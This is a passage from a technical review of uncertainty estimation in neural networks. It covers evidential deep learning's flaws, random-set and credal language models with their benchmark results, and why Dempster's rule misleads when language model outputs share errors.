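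Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman had raised a similar objection in 2022. Shen and colleagues say that the earlier proofs contain an error, but agree that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. In 2023 Bengs and his co-authors argued that no proper scoring rule may exist for learning second-order distributions, which would mean that no loss function can reliably train a network to quantify its epistemic uncertainty correctly. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues extended the criticism to networks that predict quantities and counts. They found that the networks' second-order distributions did not match the reference distribution they should match.

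*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) shows a separate problem, which is that evidential networks cannot learn from examples for which they have found no evidence. It reports large drops in accuracy on complex datasets. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) attributes this failure to gradients that shrink to zero on these examples, where learning is most needed.

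The method can detect unfamiliar inputs despite its serious theoretical flaws. Shen and colleagues argue that this is because training raises the total evidence for familiar inputs, and unfamiliar ones often end up with less. The energy score works in much the same way. Jürgens and colleagues add that detection needs only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, which can be useful even if the uncertainty values themselves mean little.

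Defenders of evidential deep learning now tend to accept this criticism and treat the method as a useful heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) does so while using the method to learn from people's clicks on search results. It adds a term that rewards spreading confidence over several explanations, and stops training early so that the network does not become certain of one. This defence is reasonable for ranking search results, but it would not reassure a doctor who wanted to know whether an uncommitted mass of 0.09 meant that the network had seen enough cases like her patient's.

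Shen and colleagues propose a more thorough fix. They train many networks on random subsets of the data, measure how much the networks disagree, and then train a single network to imitate the whole group. This network's uncertainty does fall as the amount of data grows. It was nearly the best method in their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they ran the rival methods with the recommended settings. Prediction remains fast, but training takes much more computation.

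The fixed target applies to networks that output Dirichlet distributions and use these particular losses. It also undermines systems that combine such outputs by Dempster's rule, because their starting masses do not measure the amount of evidence. Sulc uses a different loss but cites the 2022 criticism as a limitation of his own work. His loss always falls when mass moves from the whole frame to the true class, so it does not encourage the network to stay uncommitted. The proof does not cover random-set networks, but they have a related weakness because their ideal outputs are ordinary probabilities. The main experiments on random-set networks compare familiar pictures with unfamiliar ones. A more direct test would vary the number of training pictures.

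### Sets of words and sets of answers

Mubashar and colleagues apply random sets to language models. A typical vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens has too many subsets to give each one an output, so they group tokens with similar meanings into 8,000 clusters and add an output for each cluster. The model predicts a belief for every token and every cluster, converts the result to pignistic probabilities and uses those to pick the next token. Two tokens such as "baseball" and "basketball" can share mass only through a cluster that contains both or through the whole vocabulary.

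They trained three small language models both ways, on questions about short stories and on multiple-choice science questions. The random-set versions answered more of the 500 science questions correctly:

| Model | Standard version | Random-set version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Phi-2 | 87.6% | 91.8% |

The gain for Mistral is only seven questions. On the stories, the random-set answers were slightly closer to the correct ones. To test for ignorance, Mubashar and colleagues gave Llama 2 mismatched material, such as a story with a question about a different story. The average gap between belief and plausibility rose from 0.13 to 0.28. But the entropy of the standard model also rose, from 0.39 to 0.90, so the wider gap does not show that belief functions detect the mismatch better. Mubashar and colleagues did not compare their method with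 any other way of measuring uncertainty.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a credal set instead. They give one language model five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and train each with different settings on a different random sample of the data. An answer's lower bound is the lowest probability any adapter gives it, and its upper bound is the highest. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that remain possible.

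If the adapters give "Paris" probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 and no other answer more than 0.4, the system answers "Paris". If one adapter gave "Lyon" 0.65, the system would return both cities. For open questions, the system groups answers that every adapter classifies as having the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. It also adds the total probability of the answers it did not generate to each upper bound, which makes it more cautious.

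On multiple-choice questions, the three tested models committed to an answer 73 to 91 percent of the time, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. On open questions about stories, they committed to an answer 31 to 48 percent of the time when given the correct passage. When given the wrong passage, they did so only 4 to 8 percent of the time, although nobody had set a threshold for abstaining.

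How much of this comes from the bounds and how much from having five adapters? The table shows the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, on the 80 percent of questions about which each method was most certain:

| Method | Stories | Trivia with a passage | Trivia from memory | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, entropy | 79.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 97.3% |
| Semantic entropy (16 samples) | 77.5% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
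| Bayesian adapter (20 samples) | 83.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% | 99.3% |
| Five adapters, averaged | 84.5% | 92.0% | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| Five adapters, bounds | 85.0% | 91.5% | 84.5% | 99.8% |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Like the first row, it uses the original model, which was not trained on these datasets, so part of the gap to the lower rows reflects extra training. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same adapters, and they differ by at most one percentage point. The bounds helped more in some other cases, adding about 8 points for Llama on a second set of science questions and for Qwen on the stories. For Gemma, the bounds were also much better at recognising trivia questions that came with the wrong passage, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.72 for the best score from averaging. For Qwen,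 a measure of disagreement based on the averaged adapters did better than the bounds.

Manchingal and colleagues ran these tests themselves and gave the other methods their standard numbers of samples. Their own system must run five adapters for every question. For open questions, it must also search through possible answers and do further runs to compare meanings.

This approach avoids the problem that Shen and colleagues found because, as in their own fix, its uncertainty comes from disagreement between models trained on different samples. But the bounds depend on the number of adapters and how much they differ. Adding an adapter can widen the bounds but never narrow them, and all five adapters share the original model's mistakes. Agreement between them also doesn't show that an answer is safe or desirable. The Gemma adapters committed on 97 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38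 percent of harmless ones. The answers they agreed on were refusals, which is what their developers wanted, but any other shared habit would produce the same confidence.

### Are the outputs of language models independent?

Several systems use Dempster's rule or a variant of it to combine the outputs of language models and related networks. *BayesRAG* (2026) decides which documents to retrieve for a language model by combining evidence from text, images and screenshots. *EviRank* (2026) combines three views of how a language model should rank items, and *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies the rule to several views of a text to predict mental health problems. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) combines a model's evidence with that of other models in a debate, and mentions similar work on using models as judges and on detecting false statements.

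Dempster's rule requires independent sources, as *Beyond Semantics* states, but these sources seem unlikely to meet that condition. A screenshot of a page contains the text and pictures that the other two sources describe. Different views from one language model share its training data and errors. Models in a debate have read each other's arguments, and their tendency to conform blindly, which *Group Perspective Matters* aims to reduce, is itself a failure of independence.

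Suppose three models each support an answer to degree 0.7. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. But suppose the training data they share has a 0.2 probability of being wrong on this question, and each model is otherwise reliable with probability 0.875. Each model still supports the answer to degree 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, but together they support it only to degree 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³), or about 0.80. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise this above 0.8, just as adding more witnesses could not rule out the possibility that a dog might have misled Betty and Sally.

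The precautions in these systems do not address shared errors. *EviRank* discounts each view by how uncertain it is, so a confidently wrong view keeps most of its influence. *BayesRAG* gives a document a score of 0 if its sources conflict too much, but sources that share an error agree with each other. To correct for shared errors, a designer would need to measure how often the models make the same mistake on questions with known answers, and represent the common cause as a separate assumption.
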